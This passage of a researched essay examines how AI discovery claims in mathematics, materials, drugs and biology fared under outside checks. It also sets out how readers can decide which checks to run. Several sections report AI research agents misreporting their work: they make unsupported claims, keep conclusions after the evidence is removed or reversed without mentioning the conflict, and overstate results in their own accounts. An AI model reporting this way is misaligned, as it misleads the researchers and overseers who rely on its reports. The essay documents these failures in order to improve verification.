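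Two of these figures may overstate the problem, though. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks (82%), where they may not need to act on every reading, and less often in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%). The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent's first guess was right and it had nothing to revise. The figure for unsupported claims is more troubling because it was higher, at 63%, in the tasks where testing mattered most.

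Ríos-García and colleagues found that changing the scaffold made little difference and concluded that developers need to train models to reason better. Scaffolds can at least make an agent's reasoning easier to inspect. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested one that makes an agent record its hypotheses, how likely it thinks each one is, and how each result changes that estimate. In all three of the paper's materials-science tasks, the evidence moved some hypotheses from likely to unlikely and others from unlikely to likely. The estimates still depend on the agent's own interpretation of the data, but a checker can see which results changed them.

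### Whether newer models do better

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and companies have since released stronger models than any used in the chemistry study or in Kirgis and colleagues' project. The newer models are clearly better on several related tests. Kirgis and colleagues had cited a board game at which Opus 4.8 and its rivals didn't improve even after 30 attempts with notes from earlier games. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

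In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test that is closer to real science. An agent has to work out how a material conducts heat, using four experiments of its own design and a simulator that may be wrong. For instance, the real sample might contain a glued joint that the simulator leaves out. A good scientist would notice that the measurements don't fit and stop trusting the simulator. When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

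Progress is fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models still struggle to invent something new. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest to speed up the training of a language model and found that models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but that none produced a fundamentally new method.

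In October 2026, agents built on Claude still often gave answers that the evidence didn't support. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data in 22 biology tasks to see whether the agents' answers depended on them. Harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, left the answers almost unchanged. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, the agents still gave that answer often enough to earn 77% of the marks. They often noticed that the evidence was gone but answered as before. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either, and most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned that it conflicted with the evidence.

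The agents may have relied on prior knowledge of biology. Anyone with access to an agent can check a discovery claim the same way, by altering the data so that they no longer support the claim and running the analysis again. If the agent still reaches the same conclusion, the conclusion didn't come from the data.

The newest models also fall short in ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, on tasks that Epoch's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

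## Counting the outcomes and what exposed the errors

Thirty-three of the claims described so far have faced independent scrutiny or a decisive test. Each announcement has one row below, however many results it contained. The time runs from the announcement to the check that decided its label, and a dash means there is no clear date.

| Field | Claim | Outcome | Main check | Who did it | Time taken |
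|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Reclassified | Literature search | Thomas Bloom | Days |
| Mathematics | Erdős Problem 124 | Reclassified | Comparison of statements | Readers | – |
| Mathematics | Erdős Problem 333 | Reclassified | Literature search | A reader | Hours |
| Mathematics | Erdős Problem 397 | Reclassified | Literature search | A reader | – |
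| Mathematics | Erdős Problem 728 | Confirmed | Computer check, literature search | Its finders, then readers | – |
| Mathematics | Aletheia's new Erdős solutions | Narrowed | Literature search | Wouter van Doorn | Under 2 weeks |
| Mathematics | DeepMind's 9 of 353 Erdős problems | Narrowed | Comparison of statements | Adamczewski and Bloom | Months |
| Mathematics | OpenAI's First Proof answers | Narrowed | Expert reading | Outside mathematicians | 6 days |
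| Mathematics | Unit-distance counterexample | Confirmed | Expert reading | Nine mathematicians | Before announcement |
| Mathematics | OpenAI's ten results | Narrowed | Literature search | Stephen Miller and others | Days |
| Mathematics | Navier–Stokes | Contested (credit only) | Lean, for the theorem | OpenAI | Still open |
| Mathematics | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Narrowed | Expert reading | OpenAI issued the corrections | 1 day |
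| Mathematics | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Confirmed | Lean, then simpler proofs | Other researchers | Days |
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis | Confirmed | Lean | Lean and Mathlib maintainers | 1 day |
| Physics | Stephen Hsu's paper with GPT-5 | Contested | Expert reading | Critics | Still open |
| Computing | Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds | Confirmed | Re-running | Filippo Valsorda | – |
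| Computing | Attack on HAWK | Confirmed | Expert reading | HAWK's designers | 1 day, after weeks of notice |
| Computing | AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Confirmed | Re-running | Other researchers | – |
| Computing | Sakana's CUDA kernels | Narrowed | Re-running | Users of X | 1 day |
| Computing | Google's chip layouts | Contested | Re-running | San Diego team | 21 months, still open |
| Materials | GNoME's stable crystals | Contested | Literature search | Cheetham and Seshadri | Months, still open |
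| Materials | The A-Lab's 41 compounds | Narrowed | Re-analysis of raw data | Palgrave, Schoop and others | 2 months, correction after 2 years |
| Materials | MatterGen's new oxide | Reclassified | Literature search | Juelsholt | About a year or more |
| Drugs | Baricitinib for Covid-19 | Confirmed | Controlled trial | RECOVERY trial | About 2 years |
| Drugs | Zasocitinib | Contested (AI's share only) | Controlled trials, for the drug | Takeda | Still open |
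| Drugs | DSP-1181 | Failed | Phase 1 trial | Sumitomo | Years |
| Drugs | BEN-2293 | Failed | Controlled trial | BenevolentAI | Years |
| Drugs | REC-994 | Failed | Longer follow-up of a trial | Recursion | 8 months after first results |
| Drugs | Halicin | Confirmed in the laboratory | Replication | Booq and colleagues | About a year |
| Biology | Co-Scientist's hypotheses | Narrowed | Literature search | Readers and the Imperial team | – |
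| Biology | Robin's eye-disease treatment | Contested (novelty) | Literature search | Critics | Still open |
| Research agents | The first AI Scientist | Narrowed | Reading code and output | Beel and colleagues | Months |
| Research agents | AI Scientist's workshop paper | Confirmed | Blind peer review | Workshop reviewers | Before announcement |

The table leaves out claims that only their makers or hired laboratories have tested, such as the gluon formula, the attack on AES and OpenAI's protein designs. It also leaves out rentosertib, whose phase 3 trial has just begun, and EXS-21546, which Exscientia dropped before measuring any benefit. OpenAI's result on the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is too recent to label.

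Some of the labels are judgment calls. DSP-1181 failed as a drug, but the claim that AI helped design it unusually quickly still stands. Nobody seriously disputes that zasocitinib works or that the Navier–Stokes theorem is true, so someone who ignored the arguments over credit would reclassify both as confirmed.

### Totals by field

| Field | Confirmed | Narrowed | Reclassified | Withdrawn | Failed | Contested | Total |
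|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Computing | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Materials | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Drugs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Research agents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **10** | **9** | **5** | **0** | **3** | **6** | **33** |

Ten of the 33 claims stand as announced. Nobody withdrew a whole announcement because of an error, although OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts.

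Of the 11 mathematics claims in the first row that outsiders haven't confirmed, only three involve an actual or alleged mistake in an argument: First Proof, the 722 manuscripts and Hsu's paper. In the other eight, the mathematics was sound, but someone had already solved the problem, the proof answered a different question, or people disagreed about the credit. The three outright failures are all drugs, where a trial can give a clearly negative result.

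Several announcements contained many items, and these fared differently from the announcement as a whole:

| Announcement | Items announced | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's Erdős problems | 10 solutions | None was new |
| Aletheia | 5 apparently new solutions | 4 still seem new |
| DeepMind's Lean agent | 9 formal statements | All 9 proofs are valid, and 4 problems are unambiguously resolved |
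| First Proof | 6 proofs | 5 are probably correct |
| OpenAI's ten results | 10 theorems | All 10 stand, 2 with complaints about credit |
| OpenAI's October release | 722 manuscripts | OpenAI withdrew 3 and revised 14 within days |
| GNoME | 380,000 crystals | Other laboratories had made 736 |
| A-Lab | 41 compounds | The team stands by 36 |

Adding up these items would be meaningless because GNoME's would far outnumber all the others. Without GNoME, the 722 manuscripts would make up about 90% of the total.

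### Which checks exposed the problems

The 23 claims that outsiders haven't fully confirmed can also be counted by the check that exposed the problem. Some cases involved more than one check. Juelsholt, for example, traced MatterGen's oxide to papers from the 1970s and re-analysed the X-ray data. Each claim is counted once, under the check that did most to change its label.

| Check | Claims | Which |
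|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 9 | GPT-5's ten problems, Problems 333 and 397, Aletheia, OpenAI's ten results, GNoME, MatterGen, Co-Scientist, Robin |
| Expert reading | 3 | First Proof, the 722 manuscripts, Hsu's paper |
| Re-running or reading code | 3 | Sakana's kernels, Google's chip layouts, the AI Scientist |
| Trial in patients or volunteers | 3 | DSP-1181, BEN-2293, REC-994 |
| Comparison of statements | 2 | Problem 124, DeepMind's 9 of 353 |
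| Re-analysis of raw data | 1 | A-Lab |
| None of these | 2 | Navier–Stokes and zasocitinib, where the dispute is about who or what did the work |

Literature searches come first partly because they are easy to do. Anyone with a library login can do one, while testing an eczema ointment takes a company and 91 patients. Searches also find a kind of error that AI developers' own checks tend to miss. Developers can check a proof in Lean before announcing it, and the public never hears about the proofs that fail. That is probably why Lean doesn't appear in the table. The table counts only mistakes that developers missed, so a check they use routinely will rarely be the one that exposes an error publicly.

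All 23 problems came to light after the claims were announced. Developers had caught other problems earlier. DeepMind's team, for example, cut its count of new Erdős solutions from nine to five before publishing. In at least three of the ten confirmed cases, outsiders saw the work before the announcement: nine mathematicians had read the unit-distance proof, reviewers had accepted the AI Scientist's paper, and HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June.

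The companies exposed all three drug failures themselves, because they had to run the trials anyway. Outsiders raised nearly all the other problems, mostly without pay and often by accident. Van Doorn recognized Aletheia's construction because he had posted the same one.

Corrections can also be wrong. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. In fact, Sellke and Sawhney wanted the model to find published solutions, and it did.

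The checks also took very different amounts of time. At least seven of the 14 mathematical claims got their label within about a week, because checkers could read the proof or the old paper. The materials disputes took months or years, and the checks on drugs mostly took years.

### Why the totals are not error rates

The share of AI discovery claims that are true could differ greatly from the 30% in the first table, because that figure depends on which claims outsiders chose to examine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Outsiders have time to examine only 40 and mostly pick ones that look suspicious, so 20 of the 40 turn out to be wrong. The error rate in the public record is then 50%, although the real rate is 5%.

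The bias can also make the public record look too good. A company that tries 1,000 problems and announces only the ten solutions that pass its own tests may have a perfect record despite a success rate of 1%.

Both biases are present here. Famous claims attract checkers, which is why dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. OpenAI and Google together account for 13 of the 33 rows, and a smaller company's claim with the same flaws might never have been included. Much of the October release has had little outside attention, and errors in manuscripts that nobody has read won't show up as corrections. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

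### Attempt counts

An attempt count removes one of these biases, because it includes the failures. These are the main figures for open or unpublished problems in mathematics:

| Project | Problems tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | 4 apparently new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's Lean agent | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
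| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's fixed list | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | 70% |

The figure for August is hearsay. OpenAI gave no count at the time, and theHigherGeometer passed on "word on the math streets" of San Francisco that the company had tried about 500 problems. If that is right, the ten results covered about one in 50 of the problems tried.

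OpenAI did report an attempt count for October, but the 9% includes partial results. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive" but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The two rates may depend more on the choice of problems than on the model.

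Counting failed attempts also raises the apparent cost of each success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, would cost $100 to $1,000. That average excludes the unsuccessful problems. If they took just as long, all 4,000 problems would have needed 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 successes, and the cost per success would be about $1,000 to $11,000.

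Even a count of problems may not show repeated attempts at the same one. According to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent. One important exception is the October result on the zeros of the zeta function, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI says that its standard procedure did not produce this result, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing.

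The shares in the table aren't a ranking. First Proof's 70% is so high partly because its authors had already solved all ten problems and knew that each had a short proof. It is still striking, given that Daniel Litt told Scientific American after the first round that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. In the second round, thirty referees graded 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

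### A list fixed in advance

Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős comes closest to a controlled count. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures. The models had no network access or human help, and a solution counted only if Comparator accepted it.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. It disproved Problem 74, about infinite networks, in 15 hours for $218, and proved Problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247. The other 66 attempts used up their budgets. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, the average cost per solution, including failed attempts, was about $10,000, which the authors consider modest for an important open problem.

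A third success by Astra didn't count under the test's budget rules. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices when the test ran, so Epoch used an older model's rates and accidentally gave Astra almost twice the intended budget. In that run, Astra also disproved Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". At the prices OpenAI later published, the solution had cost $405, so Epoch removed it from the score, although a company would have had every reason to lead its announcement with that result.

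Epoch then did what developers usually do, and kept trying. With bigger budgets and other settings, Astra resolved five of the 68 in at least one attempt:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, all failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. "AI solves five famous Erdős problems", "AI solves two of 68" and "AI fails 172 times" all accurately describe the same model's results on the same list.

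By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. The solutions came from different models with different budgets, so the total should not be read as a score of 25%. It does show how quickly a result like "2 of 68" goes out of date. Future models may also learn the published proofs in training. Epoch's remedy for this leakage is to drop any conjecture solved before a model's knowledge cutoff and compare models on the rest.

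A fixed list has its own biases. Bloom chose problems he found interesting, and seven of them concern the same kind of set of whole numbers. A model may also find a correct proof but exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean, so the score may understate its mathematical ability.

Such lists can also change. Epoch AI dropped one problem from *open problems*, a separate collection that uses programs to check answers, because the problem's counterexample might be too large for the program to check. Epoch also added the label "human + AI" for solutions that people reached by actively directing a model and probably wouldn't have found without it.

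### How often human research fails

Human research also contains errors, so it is the fair comparison, but its measured error rate varies enormously with the definition. A *Nature* analysis in December 2023 found that journals had retracted more than 10,000 papers that year and that the retraction rate had passed 0.2%. Publishers later retracted the journal versions of only about 0.01% of preprints on bioRxiv, medRxiv and Research Square. Many preprints never reach a journal, though, and a retraction can take years.

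The closest comparison for OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts is probably arXiv, where authors also withdraw their own unreviewed work. Rao and colleagues collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, about 0.6% of the roughly 2.5 million papers then on the server. OpenAI withdrew 0.4% of its manuscripts in one day. We can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI's error rate is normal, because the arXiv withdrawals accumulated over decades and authors withdraw papers for many reasons besides errors.

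Published research looks far less reliable when measured by replication than by retraction. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. A similar project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers, largely because the published descriptions left out too much. The effects it found were typically 85% smaller than in the originals.

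The psychologists' 36% is close to the ten confirmed claims out of 33 only by coincidence. The psychologists drew their studies from particular journals and repeated the experiments, whereas most of the 33 AI claims are in fields where people check a proof or search for an older paper. Finding an older paper with the same result can undermine a claim of discovery, but it doesn't make a psychology study fail to replicate. A failed replication is also weaker evidence than a gap in a proof, because the repeat experiment may have been too small or have differed from the original in some important way.

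The comparison is more direct for drugs, because AI-designed and ordinary candidates go through the same kinds of trials. But ten completed phase 2 trials were too few to show a difference.

### The MIT preprint

One well-known case doesn't belong in the table because it was a human study of AI discovery, not a discovery by an AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint by an MIT doctoral student in economics, appeared on arXiv in December 2024. It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed company gave about a thousand of its scientists an AI tool for generating new materials. The tool supposedly led them to discover 44% more materials and raised the output of the best tenth by 81%.

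*The Atlantic*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature*'s news section covered the study. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, promoted it. Dozens of other papers cited it, and a leading economics journal had asked the author to revise and resubmit it. The study may have been received this well partly because its main result was believable. Companies in the field had long reported that machine learning cut the number of experiments they needed by half or more.

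Then someone who knew computational materials science noticed problems and took them to Acemoglu, who took them to MIT. Other readers have since listed several warning signs:

- The student was the only author of a study that would have needed close cooperation with one of the world's largest research companies.
- The experiment supposedly began in 2020, years before he started his doctorate.
- Very few companies employ that many materials scientists across such a wide range of materials.
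- The company supposedly used one kind of AI tool for ceramics, glasses and polymers, which are so different that specialists would expect separate tools.
- Nearly every measure gave a clean, statistically significant result.

In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT announced it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It said the author was no longer at the university and asked arXiv to remove the paper. Acemoglu also withdrew his support.

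MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish the findings of its review, so it isn't publicly known whether the experiment took place. The preprint is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that AI speeds up research. Unlike with the claims in the table, readers had no crystal to X-ray or code to run, and they couldn't ask the company for the data because it was anonymous. They could only check whether one student could plausibly have obtained such data.

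## Deciding how much checking a new claim needs

People who doubted the MIT preprint had little to examine except its plausibility, but most announcements allow more checks than anyone has time for. Reading one agent's logs properly can take over a hundred hours, and a drug trial takes years, so a reader has to choose which checks to do and when to stop.

### The order of checks

Start by writing down everything the announcement asserts, and beside each assertion the cheapest check that could show it to be false. Suppose a start-up announces that its research agent has discovered a compound that removes lead from drinking water:

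| Assertion | Cheapest check that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The compound is new | Search patents and chemical databases |
| It has the reported structure | Ask a crystallographer to look at the raw X-ray scan |
| It removes lead | Test a sample in tap water |
| The treated water is safe | Measure what else the compound leaves in the water |
| The agent found it | Read the agent's instructions and log |

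The next step is to cross out the assertions that don't affect your plans. A water company can ignore the first and last rows, because an old compound that a chemist found by hand would clean the water just as well. An investor in the start-up needs both, because the investment depends on a patent and on the agent being able to do it again.

The first of the remaining checks should be quick and have a good chance of exposing a fault. For example, if a patent search takes four hours and rules out 30% of such claims, while a laboratory test takes 100 hours and rules out half of them, an investor who searches first will spend 74 hours on average (4 + 0.7 × 100), and one who starts in the laboratory will spend 102 (100 + 0.5 × 4). With more than two checks, the best one to start with is the one with the smallest result when its time is divided by its chance of ruling out the claim. This works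 if the claim has to pass every check and if failing one doesn't make failing another more likely.

Mathematical claims often have a quick check of this kind. OpenAI's ten results from August fill 249 pages, but noze points out that a reader can compare them with the original problems by reading twelve formal statements. If a statement is the wrong theorem, the reader doesn't need to read its proof. Otherwise, the reader can go on to Buzzard's other questions about Lean code.

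The next step is to ask for the attempt count and the raw data. The attempt count is essential when luck could have produced the result. If the agent tried 200 useless compounds and each had a 1% chance of passing the laboratory test by accident, about two would pass. A model's failures on other problems don't make a proof any less valid, but they do add to the cost of getting it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compares OpenAI's stated cost for the ten results to a lottery win. Winning 20,000 euros with a 20-euro ticket sounds much less impressive if the winner spent 5,000 euros on tickets.

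Raw data matter most when an agent wrote the only account of the work, since agents often overstate their results. If the developer won't provide the data, the claim may still be true, but the reader should treat it as unchecked.

Finally, checking can stop when the remaining doubt would no longer change the decision, or when removing that doubt would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake. Suppose the water company's tests leave a 2% chance that the compound won't work in its pipes, which would waste $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so another test costing $5,000 isn't worth it. But if there were a 2% chance that the compound leaves a poison in the water, the company should keep testing. Similarly, a mathematician can mention a new theorem in a lecture after a quick look, but should check it much more carefully before spending a year on a paper that depends on it.

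### The chance that an accepted claim is true

Passing a check makes a claim more likely to be true, but how much more likely depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of all candidates that are true
- *t*, the share of true candidates that pass the check
- *f*, the share of false candidates that pass it.

The chance that an accepted claim is true is then:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The top of the fraction counts the true claims that pass, and the bottom counts all claims that pass. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are true. A strict check passes 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, while a lenient check passes 95% and 20%, respectively.

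| | Strict check | Lenient check |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False claims accepted | 9 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Total accepted | 89 | 275 |
| Chance that an accepted claim is true | 90% | 35% |

Most of what the lenient check accepts is wrong, even though it rejects four out of five false claims, because there are nine times as many false candidates as true ones. The strict check also has a drawback, since it rejects 20 true claims where the lenient one rejects five. A drug company looking for compounds to test further might prefer the lenient check, and a journal would want the strict one.

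The result also depends heavily on *p*. If only ten of the 1,000 candidates were true, the strict check would accept eight true claims and about ten false ones, so an accepted claim would have only a 45% chance of being true. This is another reason to ask for the attempt count, since people outside the company need the count to estimate *p*.

Real systems can do as badly as the lenient check. Only about a third of the Aletheia answers that people could grade were technically correct.

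The formula applies to one assertion at a time. Lean's *f* is close to zero for the assertion that a proof is valid, but it can be large for the assertion that the proof settles Erdős's original question, because Lean also accepts a correct proof that answers an easier question.

### A second check by the same model

One way to improve a lenient check is to run it twice and accept only claims that pass both times. This works well if the second check is independent, meaning that a false claim that passed the first check is no more likely than other false claims to pass the second.

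The lenient check accepted 95 true claims and 180 false ones. An independent second check with the same rates would pass about 90 of those true claims (95%) and 36 of the false ones (20%). A claim that passed both checks would have a 71% chance of being true, up from 35% after the first check alone.

If the second checker is another copy of the same model, it learned from the same data and will probably misread the same definition or overlook the same missing condition. If it passes 90% of the false claims that passed the first check and 99% of the true ones, 162 false claims and 94 true ones remain. The chance that a remaining claim is true rises only to 37%. If the copy always repeated the first verdict, the second check would add nothing.

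A copy of the agent's model can still be a useful critic. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, it never recommended accepting the agent's drafts. But its approval would have been weaker evidence than approval from a different model, and a different kind of check is better still. For example, someone who has read a proof line by line can ask a second person to look for a counterexample without sharing their own conclusion.

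Computer checkers can also share faults, which is why Comparator did not protect against the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

### Whether to rely on research agents

People who have thought hard about these systems disagree about how far to rely on them, partly because they want different things from research.

The case for relying on agents is strongest where a machine can check the result. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, ran to thousands of pages over several decades, more than any one person could absorb. In his view, building on formally verified machine proofs gives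 mathematicians more tools. His employer develops such systems, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Anyone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on a verified proof that nobody has read, provided someone has read the theorem's statement.

Nguyen was replying to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, so a correct result that no human understands is incomplete. In their view, famous problems were valuable because solutions almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. If a company announces a proof and moves on to the next problem, that work may never happen.

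The unit-distance counterexample supports them. People simplified the model's proof, and some of them then refuted another well-known conjecture. People have not done the same with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which Avigad and colleagues found mostly incomprehensible.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which called for a boycott of OpenAI in October, goes further. On the day Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AHM (2026) objected that no human could claim to understand it or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty. The last objection is hard to defend given the computer checks the proof has passed, but the objection about understanding remains because those checks can't show that anyone understands the proof.

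Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, finds it strange that universities rewarded people for output for decades and now blame machines for producing it efficiently.

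A third view comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who see "a growing chasm" between agents' performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so they can make agents look more capable of research in general than they are. As evidence, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor helped to write and in which expert reviewers rejected two papers by agents. Two papers are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. The Kosmos results are consistent with the claim, however, since graders found its data analyses right far more often than its interpretations.

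These views conflict less in practice than in principle. A reader can accept an agent's Lean proof of a theorem, wait for a human explanation before trying to extend it, and still want the same agent's interpretation of an experiment checked before believing it.

Kapoor and colleagues also object to assuming that slow checks must stay slow. If clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, for example, they want researchers to ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient.

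### STOC's videos and submission limits

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already adopted several new rules for its June 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding it. The organizers expected more papers, lower average quality, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

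STOC now lets each author submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and the call for papers requires every author to be human. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Authors must disclose any substantial use, but not help with grammar, and reviewers must describe how they used it.

The most unusual requirement is a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that reviewers don't have to watch the video but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video tests whether at least one person understands the result, which Lean can't do. It is a weaker test than a live seminar, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. It may also penalize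 people who understand their work but speak badly.

The limits haven't kept the numbers down. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. The public list for 2027 has 1,665. There might have been even more without the new rules, but a limit of five papers per author doesn't stop first-time submitters from sending one each. ICLR, the machine-learning conference, tried to address this by limiting new authors to one paper and everyone else to 20, according to its submission policies. ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to STOC's organizers. Some of that growth may not be due to AI, since machine learning was already expanding quickly.

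Nobody can yet say whether the videos work. STOC won't announce its decisions until 1 February 2027, and it will keep the videos private, so outsiders may never learn how many papers failed because of a bad talk.

### The Leiden Declaration and requests for access

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, covers all of mathematics but isn't binding. It asks mathematicians to include a section in each paper disclosing the AI, other software and computing resources they used. Human authors remain responsible for correctness and citations. If they can't trace where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper. The declaration also asks mathematical organizations to consider requiring that a human describe the central argument when a machine found it.

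The declaration seems to have had a modest effect on companies so far. When OpenAI published its ten results two months later, it said it respected the signatories and agreed that attribution should honestly reflect how each result came about. But it published the results on its own website, and the company took responsibility for them rather than people. According to noze, OpenAI did disclose in the accompanying files that only AI agents had reviewed the formalizations, which helps readers decide what to check.

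The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made a more detailed set of requests. Its nine members, including Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, formed the group after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. They accept no payment for the work. On 21 September, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it did not release the solutions. AGMAI asked mathematicians what the company should do and received over 600 replies.

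AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. If they do it anyway, it asks them to publish, for each result:

- the name of the model and the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- a formal proof where possible, or a clear statement of what remains unformalized.

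For a large release, the company should also report how it chose the problems and how many similarly difficult problems the model failed to solve. A reader could ask for the same information about any new mathematical claim.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and met some of these requests. It gave an attempt count and Lean code for many of the papers, but few summaries of the model's reasoning and no access to the model. The timing suggests that the advice had some influence, though OpenAI may have already planned some of this.

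Access to proofs became an issue again later that month, when OpenAI asked selected scientists to lead work on a result before its release. AGMAI replied that "understanding should develop in the open, with everyone given the same access" (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). The group saw no scientific reason for further delay, since OpenAI had said the Lean proof was finished.

Sharing a proof early with a few readers is useful because they can catch mistakes before the public sees them, as the nine mathematicians could with the unit-distance proof. But this reason is much weaker once a computer has checked the proof. Early access then mainly gives the chosen readers a head start on follow-up papers, and it leaves out anyone the company didn't think to ask, including people who might recognize an uncited idea as their own.

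### The shortage of expert readers

All of these rules depend on having enough qualified people to read. STOC's program committee has 99 members. If each of the 1,665 papers gets three reviews, each member has about 50 to do, compared with 24 for 800 papers and a committee of the same size. Members can pass some reviews on to others, but those people come from the same small field. Watching every video once would take at least 555 hours.

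In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao describes this as a change from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Proofs may be produced faster than people can verify them, and verified faster than people can write them up readably. Bloom's site already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and for many of them no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof. Some submitters say they aren't qualified to vouch for the proofs themselves.

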